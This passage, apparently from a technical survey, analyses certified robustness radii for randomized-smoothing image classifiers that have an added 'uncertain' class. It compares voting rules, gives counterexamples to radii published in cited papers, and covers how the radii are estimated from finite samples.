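R_NCL = 0.125 × (1.282 + 1.341) ≈ 0.328

For the clear input, p_max is 0.036 and the combined share is 0.996:

R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.409) ≈ 0.592

R_CC = 0.125 × (1.751 + 1.799) ≈ 0.444

R_NCL = 0.125 × (2.652 + 2.748) ≈ 0.675

With the uncertain class, R_CC is about 8% larger than R for the contested input, even though R_CC also guarantees that the answer stays confident. For the clear input, R_CC is 25% smaller than R. R_NCL is larger than R for both inputs, by 53% for the contested one and 14% for the clear one.

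*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discards the uncertain copies instead of counting them as votes, both for networks that classify the nodes of a graph and for images. It then puts the classes' shares of the remaining copies into the ordinary formula for R. For the contested input, 87% of the copies remain. A has 88.5% of these and B has 10.3%, so the formula gives a radius of 0.308.

That radius is wrong. Suppose f* returns A at every point less than 0.185 ahead of x in the direction of the attack, B at every point more than 0.335 ahead, and either C or v in between. These regions give the vote shares of the contested input. If the attacker moves x forward by 0.28, A's share of all copies falls to 35% and B's rises to 41%. B now wins among the remaining copies, although the shift is well within the supposed radius.

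The calculation does not account for the attacker also changing how many copies are discarded, and which ones. In the proof for graphs, Lai and colleagues weight each region by its share of all noisy copies. They should use its share of the copies that remain. The 19.6% gain in certified accuracy that they report on CIFAR-10 relies on the faulty radius. Counting uncertain copies as votes for v avoids the problem, because all shares are then fractions of the same total.

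### When the uncertain class increases R_CC

The difference between the contested and the clear input is an instance of a general condition. Däubener and colleagues show, by rearranging the two formulas, that R_CC is larger than R exactly when

Φ⁻¹(q_B) − Φ⁻¹(p_max) > Φ⁻¹(q_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The left side measures how much weaker A's strongest rival has become, and the right side how much weaker A has become, both on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The values for the two inputs are:

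| Input | Weakening of the strongest rival | Weakening of A | R_CC − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 0.249 | 0.103 | +0.018 |
| Clear | −0.610 | 0.576 | −0.148 |

A loses 3% of all votes in both cases, but this takes over five times as much off the radius for the clear input, because Φ⁻¹ is much steeper near 1 than around 0.8. A larger radius is therefore unlikely when A's share is close to 1, though still possible if almost all the copies f is uncertain about would otherwise have gone to other classes.

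R_CC can exceed R only if the uncertain votes also come mainly from the runner-up, B. A never gains votes, so its strongest rival must have a smaller share than before. The uncertain class v counts as a rival too, so its share must be smaller than the share B had under f. This was true for the contested input, where v took 13% of the votes and B had 19% under f, but not for the clear input, where v took 3.6% and B had only 0.8%.

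The same reasoning limits the possible gain. Any votes that B loses go to v, so the stronger of the two must have at least half of B's old share. R_CC therefore cannot exceed R by more than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q_B) − Φ⁻¹(q_B/2)).

This allows at most 0.054 for the contested input and 0.030 for the clear one. The limit is reached only if v takes exactly half of B's votes and none of A's. R_NCL has no such limit, because votes for v count in A's favour.

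### Where the uncertain region should lie

A flat boundary between two classes shows what these conditions mean in the input space. Let the boundary lie at a distance d from x, with A on the near side and B on the far side. Then R = d. Now let f be uncertain in a strip along the boundary that extends a width w_A into A's side and w_B into B's side. As long as v gets fewer votes than B, the formulas reduce to

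R_CC = d + (w_B − w_A)/2 and R_NCL = d + w_B.

R_CC is then the distance to the middle of the strip, and R_NCL the distance to its far edge, where f starts to return B. For d = 0.20 and σ = 0.25, three strips of the same total width give:

| w_A | w_B | Share of A | Share of v | Share of B | R_CC | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.764 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.726 | 0.116 | 0.159 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
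| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.684 | 0.126 | 0.189 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

A thin symmetric strip leaves R_CC equal to R, so the guarantee covers the same distance as before and now also ensures a confident answer. If the strip is wide enough for v to get more votes than B, R_CC falls below R. With w_A = w_B = 0.10, v gets 23% of the votes and R_CC drops to 0.14.

Increasing R_CC requires the strip to lie mostly on B's side. This happens if the network's confidence rises quickly as the input moves into A's region and slowly as it moves into B's. Däubener and colleagues consider this asymmetry ideal for an uncertainty score and note that nobody has yet explored it.

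At least for a flat boundary, the strip that raises R_CC from 0.20 to 0.23 for an image of class A lowers it from 0.20 to 0.17 for an image of class B at the same distance on the other side, because the asymmetry is reversed there. Asymmetry therefore helps overall only where real images lie mostly on one side of the boundary, for instance where f has a pocket of wrong labels that hardly any natural image falls into.

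In practice R_CC rarely exceeds R. Däubener and colleagues compared the two radii image by image for nine combinations of model, dataset and noise level, with entropy as the score. R_CC was larger for between 0.6% and 8.2% of the correctly classified images. On ImageNet, R_CC exactly equaled R for 69% to 95% of these images, mostly because f was uncertain on almost none of their noisy copies. The 8.2% came from a CIFAR-10 model whose classifier had confidence-calibrated adversarial training, and R_CC was smaller than R for 87% of that model's images. The possible increase over R is therefore a poor reason to add an uncertain class. The stronger reasons are the "uncertain" answer itself and the larger R_NCL.

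### When nearly everything is uncertain

A large R_NCL does not by itself show that a classifier is good. As θ falls, p_A + p_v can only rise and p_B can only fall, so R_NCL never shrinks as long as A still wins the vote. R_CC may rise at first, but it must eventually fall. The contested input shows both effects:

| Threshold | A | v | B | C | R_CC | R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0.80 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
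| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.582 |

With the low threshold, R_NCL is almost three times R, yet the slightest perturbation may turn the answer into "uncertain".

If θ is so low that f* labels every point uncertain, then p_v = 1 and p_B = 0, and the formula for R_NCL gives infinity. In a sense this is right, since a classifier that always answers "uncertain" is never confidently wrong. But it is also never correct, and the formula does not strictly apply because v has won the vote. Däubener and colleagues give this case as the reason to want both radii to be large. Anyone who lowers θ to increase R_NCL should also watch accuracy and R_CC.

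Unlike R_CC, R_NCL may or may not hold for a deployed system, depending on the system's voting rule. Its derivation compares the votes for B with the combined votes for A and v, but a system has to return a single label, and A and v can together have more votes than B even if neither does alone.

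## Choosing the voting rule: when the guarantee against confident errors holds

Däubener and colleagues define g by plurality, so it returns the label with the most votes. They state that g returns A or v at every point within R_NCL of x. Their proof shows only that A and v together keep more votes than B, which is not enough under plurality because B could still have more votes than either one alone.

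### A counterexample on a line

Take inputs on a number line, with σ = 1 and x = 0. Let f* return A below 0.5, v from 0.5 to 1.0, and B above 1.0. At x, A and v together have a share of Φ(1) = 0.841 and B has 0.159, so

R_NCL = ½ × (1 + 1) = 1.0.

The table shows what happens to the votes as an attacker moves the input to the right.

| Position | A | v | B | A and v together | Plurality answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
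| 0 | 0.691 | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.841 | A |
| 0.60 | 0.460 | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.655 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0.401 | 0.599 | tie of A and B |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.195 | 0.460 | 0.540 | B |
| 1.10 | 0.274 | 0.186 | 0.540 | 0.460 | B |

At 0.90 the attacker is still inside R_NCL, and A and v together still have more votes than B, as proved, but g returns B. It switches directly from A to B at 0.75 and never returns "uncertain", because v never has more than a fifth of the votes. If A is a stop sign and B a yield sign, the car makes the confident error that the radius was meant to exclude.

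A wider uncertain strip helps, but it does not make the claim true. When the strip lies between two flat boundaries, R_NCL is the distance to its far edge. With the noise centred on that edge, B has half the votes, while A and v share the other half. B therefore leads both there, and must have taken the lead before the edge, at a distance smaller than R_NCL. The strip must also be at least 0.86σ wide for plurality to return "uncertain" anywhere along the line.

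The failure can also occur with more than two ordinary classes. For any vote shares in which v has some votes, there is a base classifier for which B has as many votes as A and v combined at distance exactly R_NCL. B then has more votes than either one alone, so g already returns an ordinary class other than A. A certificate must hold for every base classifier with the measured vote shares, even though real networks are seldom this unfavourable and a particular network may well be safe out to R_NCL.

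Däubener and colleagues posted their paper in October 2024, and no later version or correction seems to have appeared. The gap follows from the paper's definitions. To close it, one can either keep plurality and certify a smaller radius, or keep R_NCL and change the voting rule.

### What plurality does guarantee

Under plurality, g can return a wrong class only if that class has more votes than A. It is therefore enough that A stays ahead of every other ordinary class. By the shift inequalities, this holds within

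R_AB = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where B is the strongest ordinary class other than A. The formula looks like the one for R, but the shares are those under f*, and they no longer sum to 1 without v. Within R_AB, g returns either A or "uncertain". In the counterexample R_AB = ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, which is exactly where the answer changes.

R_AB is at least as large as R_CC, because it doesn't count v as a rival to A, and at most as large as R_NCL, because it doesn't add v's votes to A's. Unlike R_NCL, it can be smaller than R. It exceeds R only when the uncertain class lowers Φ⁻¹ of B's probability more than it lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's.

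For the contested input from the previous section, B weakens by 0.463 and A by 0.103, so R_AB is 0.260, compared with 0.215 for R. For the clear input, B weakens by 0.339 and A by 0.576, so R_AB is 0.562, below the 0.592 that the same network had without an uncertain class. Adding the class to guard against confident errors would therefore shorten the distance over which they are provably impossible for the clear input.

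If the flat boundary from the previous section lies at distance d, and the uncertain strip extends w_A into A's side and w_B into B's side, then R_AB = d + (w_B − w_A)/2. When w_A = w_B, R_AB equals R however wide the strip is, whereas R_NCL increases with w_B.

When v has many votes, R_AB is too cautious, since v may win at the point where B overtakes A. A second argument covers this case. The larger of A and v has at least half of their combined share, so no other class can win while

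Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v) − r/σ) > 2 · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

The left side is the lowest possible combined share of A and v after a perturbation of length r, and the right side is twice the highest possible share of B. One can solve for r numerically. If B is the only other class, the condition is that B's share of the votes stays below one third, which gives r < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) − 0.431).

Both arguments are valid, so one can certify the larger of the two radii. For the contested input, the second argument gives only 0.222, so R_AB is better. For the clear input, it gives 0.571, slightly more than R_AB but less than R. The difference is large when nearly half the copies are uncertain. At the earlier low threshold, where the contested input had shares of 0.50 for A, 0.49 for v and 0.01 for B, R_AB is 0.291 and the second radius is 0.474. R_NCL, at 0.582, overstates both.

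### Voting rules under which R_NCL holds

The other fix is to change the rule so that B needs more votes to win. The new rule must treat all ordinary classes alike, because A is the class that won at the clean input, and a deployed system that receives an altered image cannot identify that class. The system therefore cannot treat A and v as a single label, although doing so would match the proof.

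One rule that works, the combined rule, has g return a class only if that class has more votes than v and any other single class combined, and answer "uncertain" otherwise. To return B, g would need more votes for B than for A and v combined, which the proof of R_NCL rules out. The combined rule is the weakest change that turns the original argument into a valid guarantee for g's answers.

The majority rule is simpler: return a class only if it has more than half of all the votes, v included, and answer "uncertain" otherwise. Any class that passes this test also passes the combined one, so R_NCL still holds. In fact the majority rule protects slightly further. By the shift inequalities, B's share stays at or below one half as long as

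r ≤ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B).

This radius is exact, because if B occupies everything beyond a flat boundary, its share exceeds one half once the perturbation is longer than the radius. The radius is never smaller than R_NCL, because p_A + p_v is at most 1 − p_B. The two radii are equal when A and B are the only ordinary classes with votes, and the combined rule and the majority rule then give the same answers.

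On the line in the counterexample, majority voting returns A up to 0.5, "uncertain" from 0.5 to 1.0, and B beyond 1.0. These are exactly the three regions of f*, whereas plurality voting never returns "uncertain" on this line.

The segmentation method of Fischer and colleagues already uses the majority rule when its threshold τ is one half. The prediction procedure in the 2024 paper instead tests for a plurality, checking whether the leading label has significantly more votes than the next one. Adopting the majority rule therefore means changing both the certificate and the prediction code, which must test whether the leading class has more than half of the votes.

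Däubener and colleagues estimate R_NCL by merging the predicted class and the uncertain class before they count votes. Their headline result, a radius up to 20.93% larger than R on CIFAR-10, therefore applies to the combined votes and not to the answers of their plurality classifier. The same radii become valid under the majority rule, but one would have to recompute accuracy and R_CC because g would abstain on some images it now answers.

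### What the stricter rules cost

The stricter rules make it harder for A to win, too. Under the majority rule, g keeps returning A only while A has more than half of the votes, so the consistent-and-confident radius becomes

R_CC = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Under the combined rule, A has to outpoll v and B together, which gives

R_CC = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_v + p_B)).

The next table compares the rules on the two worked inputs, both with σ = 0.25. "Stays A" is the radius within which g keeps returning A. "No other class" is the radius within which g returns A or abstains. For plurality with v, the table uses R_AB.

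| Voting rule | Contested: stays A | Contested: no other class | Clear: stays A | Clear: no other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no uncertain class | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Majority, no uncertain class | 0.210 | 0.219 | 0.582 | 0.602 |
| Plurality with v | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.444 | 0.562 |
| Combined rule with v | 0.189 | 0.328 | 0.439 | 0.675 |
| Majority with v | 0.185 | 0.335 | 0.438 | 0.687 |
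| Uncertain copies discarded | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

For the clear input, moving from plurality to majority shortens the distance over which the answer stays A by only about 1% and increases the protection against confident errors by 22%. The contested input loses more, with the first radius falling by 21% and the second rising by 29%. Its enlarged R_CC, which was slightly larger than R under plurality, disappears under both stricter rules.

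Without an uncertain class, the majority rule alone extends the protection of the contested input only from 0.215 to 0.219 (second row), because nearly every vote that A loses goes to B. Most of the total gain comes from copies that f* labels v instead of B, but g benefits fully from them only if the voting rule stops B from winning with a minority of the votes.

The majority rule also returns no class when none has more than half of the votes on the clean image, a drawback the table does not show. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary smoothing, where the short formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, while the formula with both p_A and p_B may still give a positive radius. The difference matters most under heavy noise, which spreads the votes over more classes.

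Suppose A has 45% of the votes, v 30%, B 20% and C 5%. Plurality returns A and, with σ = 0.25, certifies that no other class wins within 0.089. The majority rule returns "uncertain", as does the combined rule, since v and B together have 50%. Losing such a weak certificate may be acceptable if the system can pass doubtful images to a person, but it may not be if the system has to act on most images.

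The voting rule also changes what "uncertain" means. Under plurality it means that v won, but under a majority rule it can also mean that f was confident on every copy but split evenly between two classes. These cases call for different remedies, so it is sensible to record the vote shares along with the answer.

### Discarding uncertain copies instead

The last row of the table is for a classifier that never answers "uncertain". It ignores the copies labelled v and returns the ordinary class with the most votes among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that R_AB is a valid radius for this rule, provided p_A and p_B are shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones. This holds because discarding copies changes the total but not the order of the ordinary classes. They also show that when there are two classes,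 p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Their worst case has the same layout as the counterexample, with A and B on opposite half-lines and a discarded interval between them.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues, whose smoothed classifier also always names a class, use the upper bound 1 − p_A − p_v instead of measuring p_B, which turns R_AB into (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) + Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_v)). For the contested input this radius is 0.253, compared with 0.210 from the short formula σΦ⁻¹ applied to A's original share of 0.80. For the clear input it is 0.550, compared with 0.582. Rejection increases the radius when the rejected copies would mostly have gone to wrong classes, and decreases it when too many would have gone to A. In the contested input, 10 of the 13 percentage points of uncertain votes came from B, but in the clear one, 3 of the 3.6 points came from A.

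On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report that adding a rejector to denoised smoothing considerably improves accuracy on unaltered images, mainly at medium and large σ, without reducing robustness. Their setting favours rejection because a pretrained classifier is often unsure about denoised images and therefore casts many poor votes that a rejector can remove.

Khilji and colleagues tested the same bound in a less favourable setting and found a loss. They used a CIFAR-10 network released by Lai and colleagues, with σ = 0.25, and discarded every noisy copy on which its confidence was 0.9 or less. About half the copies remained. The table gives the percentage of test images certified at radius 0.5, for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,021 similar images.

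| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No copies discarded | 39.2 | 24.0 |
| Copies discarded, bound of Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 32.2 | 17.6 |
| Copies discarded, every rival class bounded separately | 31.4 | 17.1 |
| Copies discarded, shares of the surviving copies (invalid) | 60.1 | 44.1 |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 78.7% to 76.0%. In a separate comparison of nine confidence thresholds, certified accuracy was highest when nothing was discarded. These results are for one network trained on noisy images, so a rejector could still be useful in front of a classifier that handles noise badly.

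The invalid row uses the shortcut of Lai and colleagues, which the previous section showed to be flawed. It appears to certify nearly twice as many images as the valid calculations for the same classifier. Khilji and colleagues also checked whether the flaw matters on real images. They chose 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 without looking at the network's output, searched for perturbations inside the radii that the shortcut gives, and confirmed that the answer changed for 12 of them. That count is a lower limit, since a better search might have found more.

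The shortcut of computing the radius from the shares of the surviving copies cannot be fixed with a safety factor, because a class can have a large share even when very few copies survive. On a line with σ = 1, let f* return A below −3, B above 3 and v everywhere between. At x = −0.33, only about 0.4% of the copies survive, and 90% of those go to A. The shortcut gives a radius of 1.28, but the answer changes to B after a move of 0.33. Moving the A and B regions farther apart can bring this change arbitrarily close to x while A's share of the surviving copies stays at 90%.

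Khilji and colleagues prove one exception, that the shortcut is valid when the region of surviving inputs is convex. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Filtering by confidence rarely produces such a region, because a line from an input confidently classified as A to one confidently classified as B normally crosses an uncertain strip, which the filter removes.

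For some non-convex regions, they derived a different valid certificate from a limit on how widely the surviving copies can spread. They tested it on CIFAR-10.2, another newer test set, with a filter that keeps only copies in two narrow parallel bands. At radius 0.2, this certificate covered 892 of 2,000 images, compared with 725 for R_AB on the same filtered classifier and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

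## Estimating the radii from a finite number of votes

The radii in the earlier sections use exact vote shares, but in practice we have only vote counts. A certificate therefore needs a lower bound on A's share and an upper bound on the shares of its rivals, and it holds only with a stated probability.

### Predicting a label

PREDICT, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, classifies n noisy copies of the input and takes the two largest class counts, n_A and n_B. It then computes the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly in either direction. If this p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class; otherwise it abstains.

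The test comes from Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, who wanted to know when the leader of a poll is really ahead. In their example, a poll of 890 voters gives the leading candidate 276 votes and the next one 214, for a p-value of 0.006. With the usual α = 0.001, PREDICT would abstain on such a split. One might expect the test to need a correction for picking the two leaders after seeing the counts, but Hung and Fithian proved that making it two-sided is correction enough, however many classes there are. (*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) points out that part of their work implicitly treats a p-value as uniformly distributed when it isn't, and derives a valid test.)

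The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is then at most α. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. On most of the images where PREDICT abstained, g was wrong anyway, so accuracy was still 65%, compared with 69% for 10,000 copies.

With an uncertain class, v counts as one more label. For the majority rule, one can use the same two-sided test with n − n_A in place of n_B. For 100 copies and α = 0.001, the leading label then needs at least 67 votes.

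### Certifying a radius

CERTIFY, the companion procedure for radii, works in two stages:

1. Draw a small sample, typically 100 noisy copies, and take the class with the most votes as the guess for A.
2. Draw a fresh sample of n copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class. Compute a lower bound L on its share that is too high with probability at most α. If L is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

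The second sample has to be fresh because the first stage picks the class with the highest count, and that count tends to overstate the class's share. A wrong guess in the first stage does not weaken the guarantee, because if another class really leads, the guessed class has a share of at most one half, and L exceeds one half with probability at most α.

L is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k votes out of n, it is the smallest share p at which k or more votes would still occur with probability above α:

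L = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

CERTIFY uses 1 − L as the upper bound for every other class, which gives the short formula. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes that don't go to A usually go to a single runner-up, so this bound is rarely very loose.

If A gets exactly 80,000 of 100,000 votes on the contested input from the earlier sections, before the uncertain class is added, L is 0.7961 and the certified radius is 0.207. The exact shares gave 0.215 with the full formula and 0.210 with the short one. For the clear input, with 99,000 votes for A, the estimated radius is 0.572 instead of 0.592. With only 1,000 copies split in the same proportions, the radii would be 0.175 and 0.494, so using 100,000 copies increases them by only about a sixth.

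### What the failure probability promises

With α = 0.001, the probability that CERTIFY returns a false certificate is at most one in a thousand for any fixed input. This probability is over the sampled noise, so the guarantee also covers unusual inputs and inputs an attacker has altered. When a bound fails, the radius is usually only slightly too large.

The guarantee applies to a single run of CERTIFY. Repeating it a hundred times on one image and keeping the largest radius can produce a false certificate with probability up to 9.5%. Adding more votes to a disappointing run and recomputing the bound causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

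The level α does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. With α = 0.001, up to 0.1% of the images in a large test set may receive a false certificate. If only 1% of images receive a certificate at some large radius, a tenth of those certificates could be false.

Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore itself an estimate. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct it. If CERTIFY certifies a share a of m test images at the required radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

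(1/(1 − α)) · ( a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers their 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%. They considered the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected figures, as most later papers do.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose all n copies get the same label. A class with share p produces such a result with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is L = α^(1/n), and no certificate can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

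| Copies n | Bound L if all votes agree | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. Raising σ is the only practical way to certify much larger radii.

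The ceiling also hides differences between the radii. If every copy is a confident vote for A, the estimates of R, R_CC and R_NCL are equal, whatever the exact radii are. Däubener and colleagues used 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 for their vision transformer to save computation, which lowers the ceiling from 1.91 to 1.60 at its σ of 0.5.

Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound being cautious. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound cannot fail with probability exactly α for every possible share. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) removes this slack by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1 and replacing the condition in the definition of L with

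P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α.

This version fails with probability exactly α, and no valid bound is tighter. The gain is largest when nearly all votes agree. With 100,000 unanimous votes, a typical draw of W raises the ceiling on the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If W falls below α, however, no share meets the condition and the radius is infinite. This happens in one unanimous run in a thousand, which is within the allowed error but awkward to explain to a user. Redrawing W to get a better result would also invalidate the guarantee.

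### Estimating the runner-up separately

The bound 1 − L is loose when the votes against A are split among several classes. Suppose A has 48% of the votes, B has 25%, and several smaller classes share the rest. CERTIFY abstains because A has less than half. But with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, bounding A and B separately gives a radius of about 0.075.

Däubener and colleagues change the procedure to use such cases. They draw 1,000 copies in the first stage and apply the test of Hung and Fithian twice, first to the leader against the runner-up and then to the runner-up against the third-place class. If the first test fails, the procedure abstains. If both succeed, it draws a fresh sample to compute a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, each with failure probability α/2, and uses them in the full formula. If only the first succeeds, it uses 1 − L as the upper bound on p_B, as before.

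Däubener and colleagues found a runner-up in about 30% of cases. The rest probably include many easy images, because a runner-up needs at least 11 of the 1,000 votes even when no third class gets any, and on the clear input B would get only about eight. The method also doesn't help when two rivals are nearly tied, since neither is clearly the runner-up, although separate bounds on both would be useful. They call the resulting improvements in certified accuracy minor. For the contested input, without an uncertain class, the radius rises from 0.207 to 0.211.

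Their first stage also rejects a few inputs that CERTIFY would certify. With two classes and 1,000 votes, the leader needs to be ahead by about 104 votes to pass. An input split 54 to 46 usually fails, though 100,000 votes would easily show that A has more than half. Such inputs have small radii, so losing their certificates matters little.

### Does the total error stay at α?

Däubener and colleagues state that their certificates are false with probability at most α. In the proof, they count only failures of the two bounds from the second sample, each of which has probability α/2. But the upper bound applies to the class chosen as runner-up in the first stage. If that choice is wrong, the true runner-up may have a larger share, which the procedure does not bound. They bound the probability of a wrong ranking by α in a separate part of the same proposition, but do not include it in the certificates'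 error probability.

A further source of error seems to lie in the pseudocode. If the two bounds sum to more than 1, the procedure discards them, recomputes the bound on p_A with failure probability α instead of α/2, and uses 1 − L for B. Choosing an interval after seeing the counts normally needs its own allowance. A union bound, which adds up the probabilities of everything that can go wrong, then gives

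α (wrong ranking) + α (bound on p_A, at its looser level) + α/2 (bound on p_B) = 2.5α.

However, the switch is harmless because it never happens. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for n_B votes is 1 minus the lower bound for n − n_B votes at the same level. B can get at most the votes that A does not, so the upper bound for B is at most 1 minus the lower bound for A, and the two never sum to more than 1 (except through rounding error when A and B have all the votes). Without the switch, the total error probability is 2α, or 0.002 instead of 0.001.

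The real error is probably closer to α. Two classes that 1,000 votes put in the wrong order usually have similar shares, so an upper bound for one often covers the other as well. Still, the stated guarantee needs a proof, and the repairs are cheap:

- Run the first-stage tests at α/2 and each of the two bounds at α/4, so that everything sums to α. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α, so this should cost little.
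- Return to 1 − L, which does not need a runner-up.
- Bound every rival class, so that it does not matter which one is the runner-up.

### Bounds with an uncertain class

Khilji and colleagues give a procedure of the last kind. They wrote it for a classifier that discards uncertain copies, but it also gives a valid R_AB under plurality with v. After guessing A from a small sample, one draws n fresh copies and counts the votes for every label, always dividing by n and never by the number of confident copies. The failure probability is split into three equal parts:

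1. α/3 for a lower bound on p_A.
2. α/3 for a lower bound on p_A + p_v. Subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on every other class.
3. α/3 for separate upper bounds on the rival classes, divided equally among them.

The largest bound from step 3 and the single bound from step 2 are both valid upper bounds on the strongest rival's share, so one uses the smaller. Step 3 gives the smaller bound when the strongest rival's share is well below the combined share of all rivals, and step 2 does when there are very many classes with few votes each.

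For R_CC, v counts as a competing label, so one needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on the probability of every other label, including v. Däubener and colleagues instead apply their runner-up procedure to the enlarged set of labels. For R_NCL, they count the votes for A and v together, which gives valid bounds on the combined probability as long as A has already been chosen using a separate sample.

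The majority rule makes estimation simpler. Applying σΦ⁻¹ to a lower bound on p_A gives a radius within which the answer stays A, and applying it to a lower bound on p_A + p_v gives a radius within which no other class can win. If each bound fails with probability at most α/2, both radii hold with probability at least 1 − α. A wrong guess for A again doesn't invalidate the radii, because each bound applies to whichever class the first stage picked.

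The next table shows how much estimation reduces the radii for the two worked inputs, with σ = 0.25, ten classes, α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes that match the exact shares. The row for R uses 1 − L, the row for R_AB uses the procedure of Khilji and colleagues, and the majority rows use the two simple bounds.

| Radius | Contested: exact | Contested: estimated | Clear: exact | Clear: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
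| R, no uncertain class | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.592 | 0.572 |
| R_AB, plurality with v | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.562 | 0.550 |
| Majority with v: stays A | 0.185 | 0.181 | 0.438 | 0.432 |
| Majority with v: no other class | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.687 | 0.649 |

Bounding every rival barely lowers the estimate. On the contested input, bounding only B, at α/2, would give 0.256 instead of 0.255. With 1,000 classes, the estimate still rounds to 0.255. The estimates in the last row drop more because their bound treats B and C as one class. Separate bounds on the rivals would raise them to about 0.330 and 0.669.

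### Fewer votes for the same guarantee

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 hours. An uncertainty score such as entropy adds almost no time, because it uses class probabilities that the network already computes. A score that needs several passes through the network for each noisy copy, such as one from Monte Carlo dropout, multiplies the time.

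Often one only needs to know whether an input is certified at a fixed radius r. Under the short formula, this means deciding whether A's share exceeds Φ(r/σ). A few hundred votes are enough to decide this for many inputs, but an ordinary confidence bound requires choosing the number of votes n in advance.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all these intervals contain the true share. One can therefore keep collecting votes until the interval lies entirely above or below Φ(r/σ).

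One way to build such a sequence is to compute a new interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... votes and to allow the k-th interval a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so that these probabilities sum to α. Another way is to imagine a gambler who bets on each vote. For every candidate share p, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and plays at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. After t votes, of which H went to A, the gambler bets the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the current wealth on A and the rest against A. If p is the true share, the wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so one can rule out p as soon as it does.

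On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed 531 votes on average to decide whether an image was certified at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2.0. An earlier scheme that tried a few preset sample sizes in turn needed 1,976 and 4,623 votes. In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues found that the betting method cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

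The number of votes saved depends on the question. An input whose share is very close to Φ(r/σ) can still require an enormous number of votes, so a deployed system needs a limit after which it stops without certifying the input. Estimating a share to within 0.01 also still takes many votes, about 200,000 on average in Voráček's test.

Confidence sequences keep the guarantee for each individual input, and extending them to an uncertain class requires no new theory. Under the majority rule, one sequence can track the votes for A and another can track the combined votes for A and v, each with failure probability α/2. Both sequences can use the same noisy copies.

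### Replacing the votes with a prediction

Three methods from 2026 avoid most or all of the voting, and all of them weaken the guarantee.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, counts 100,000 draws from an approximate distribution of class probabilities instead of real votes, so the network processes the image only once. Certification took 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

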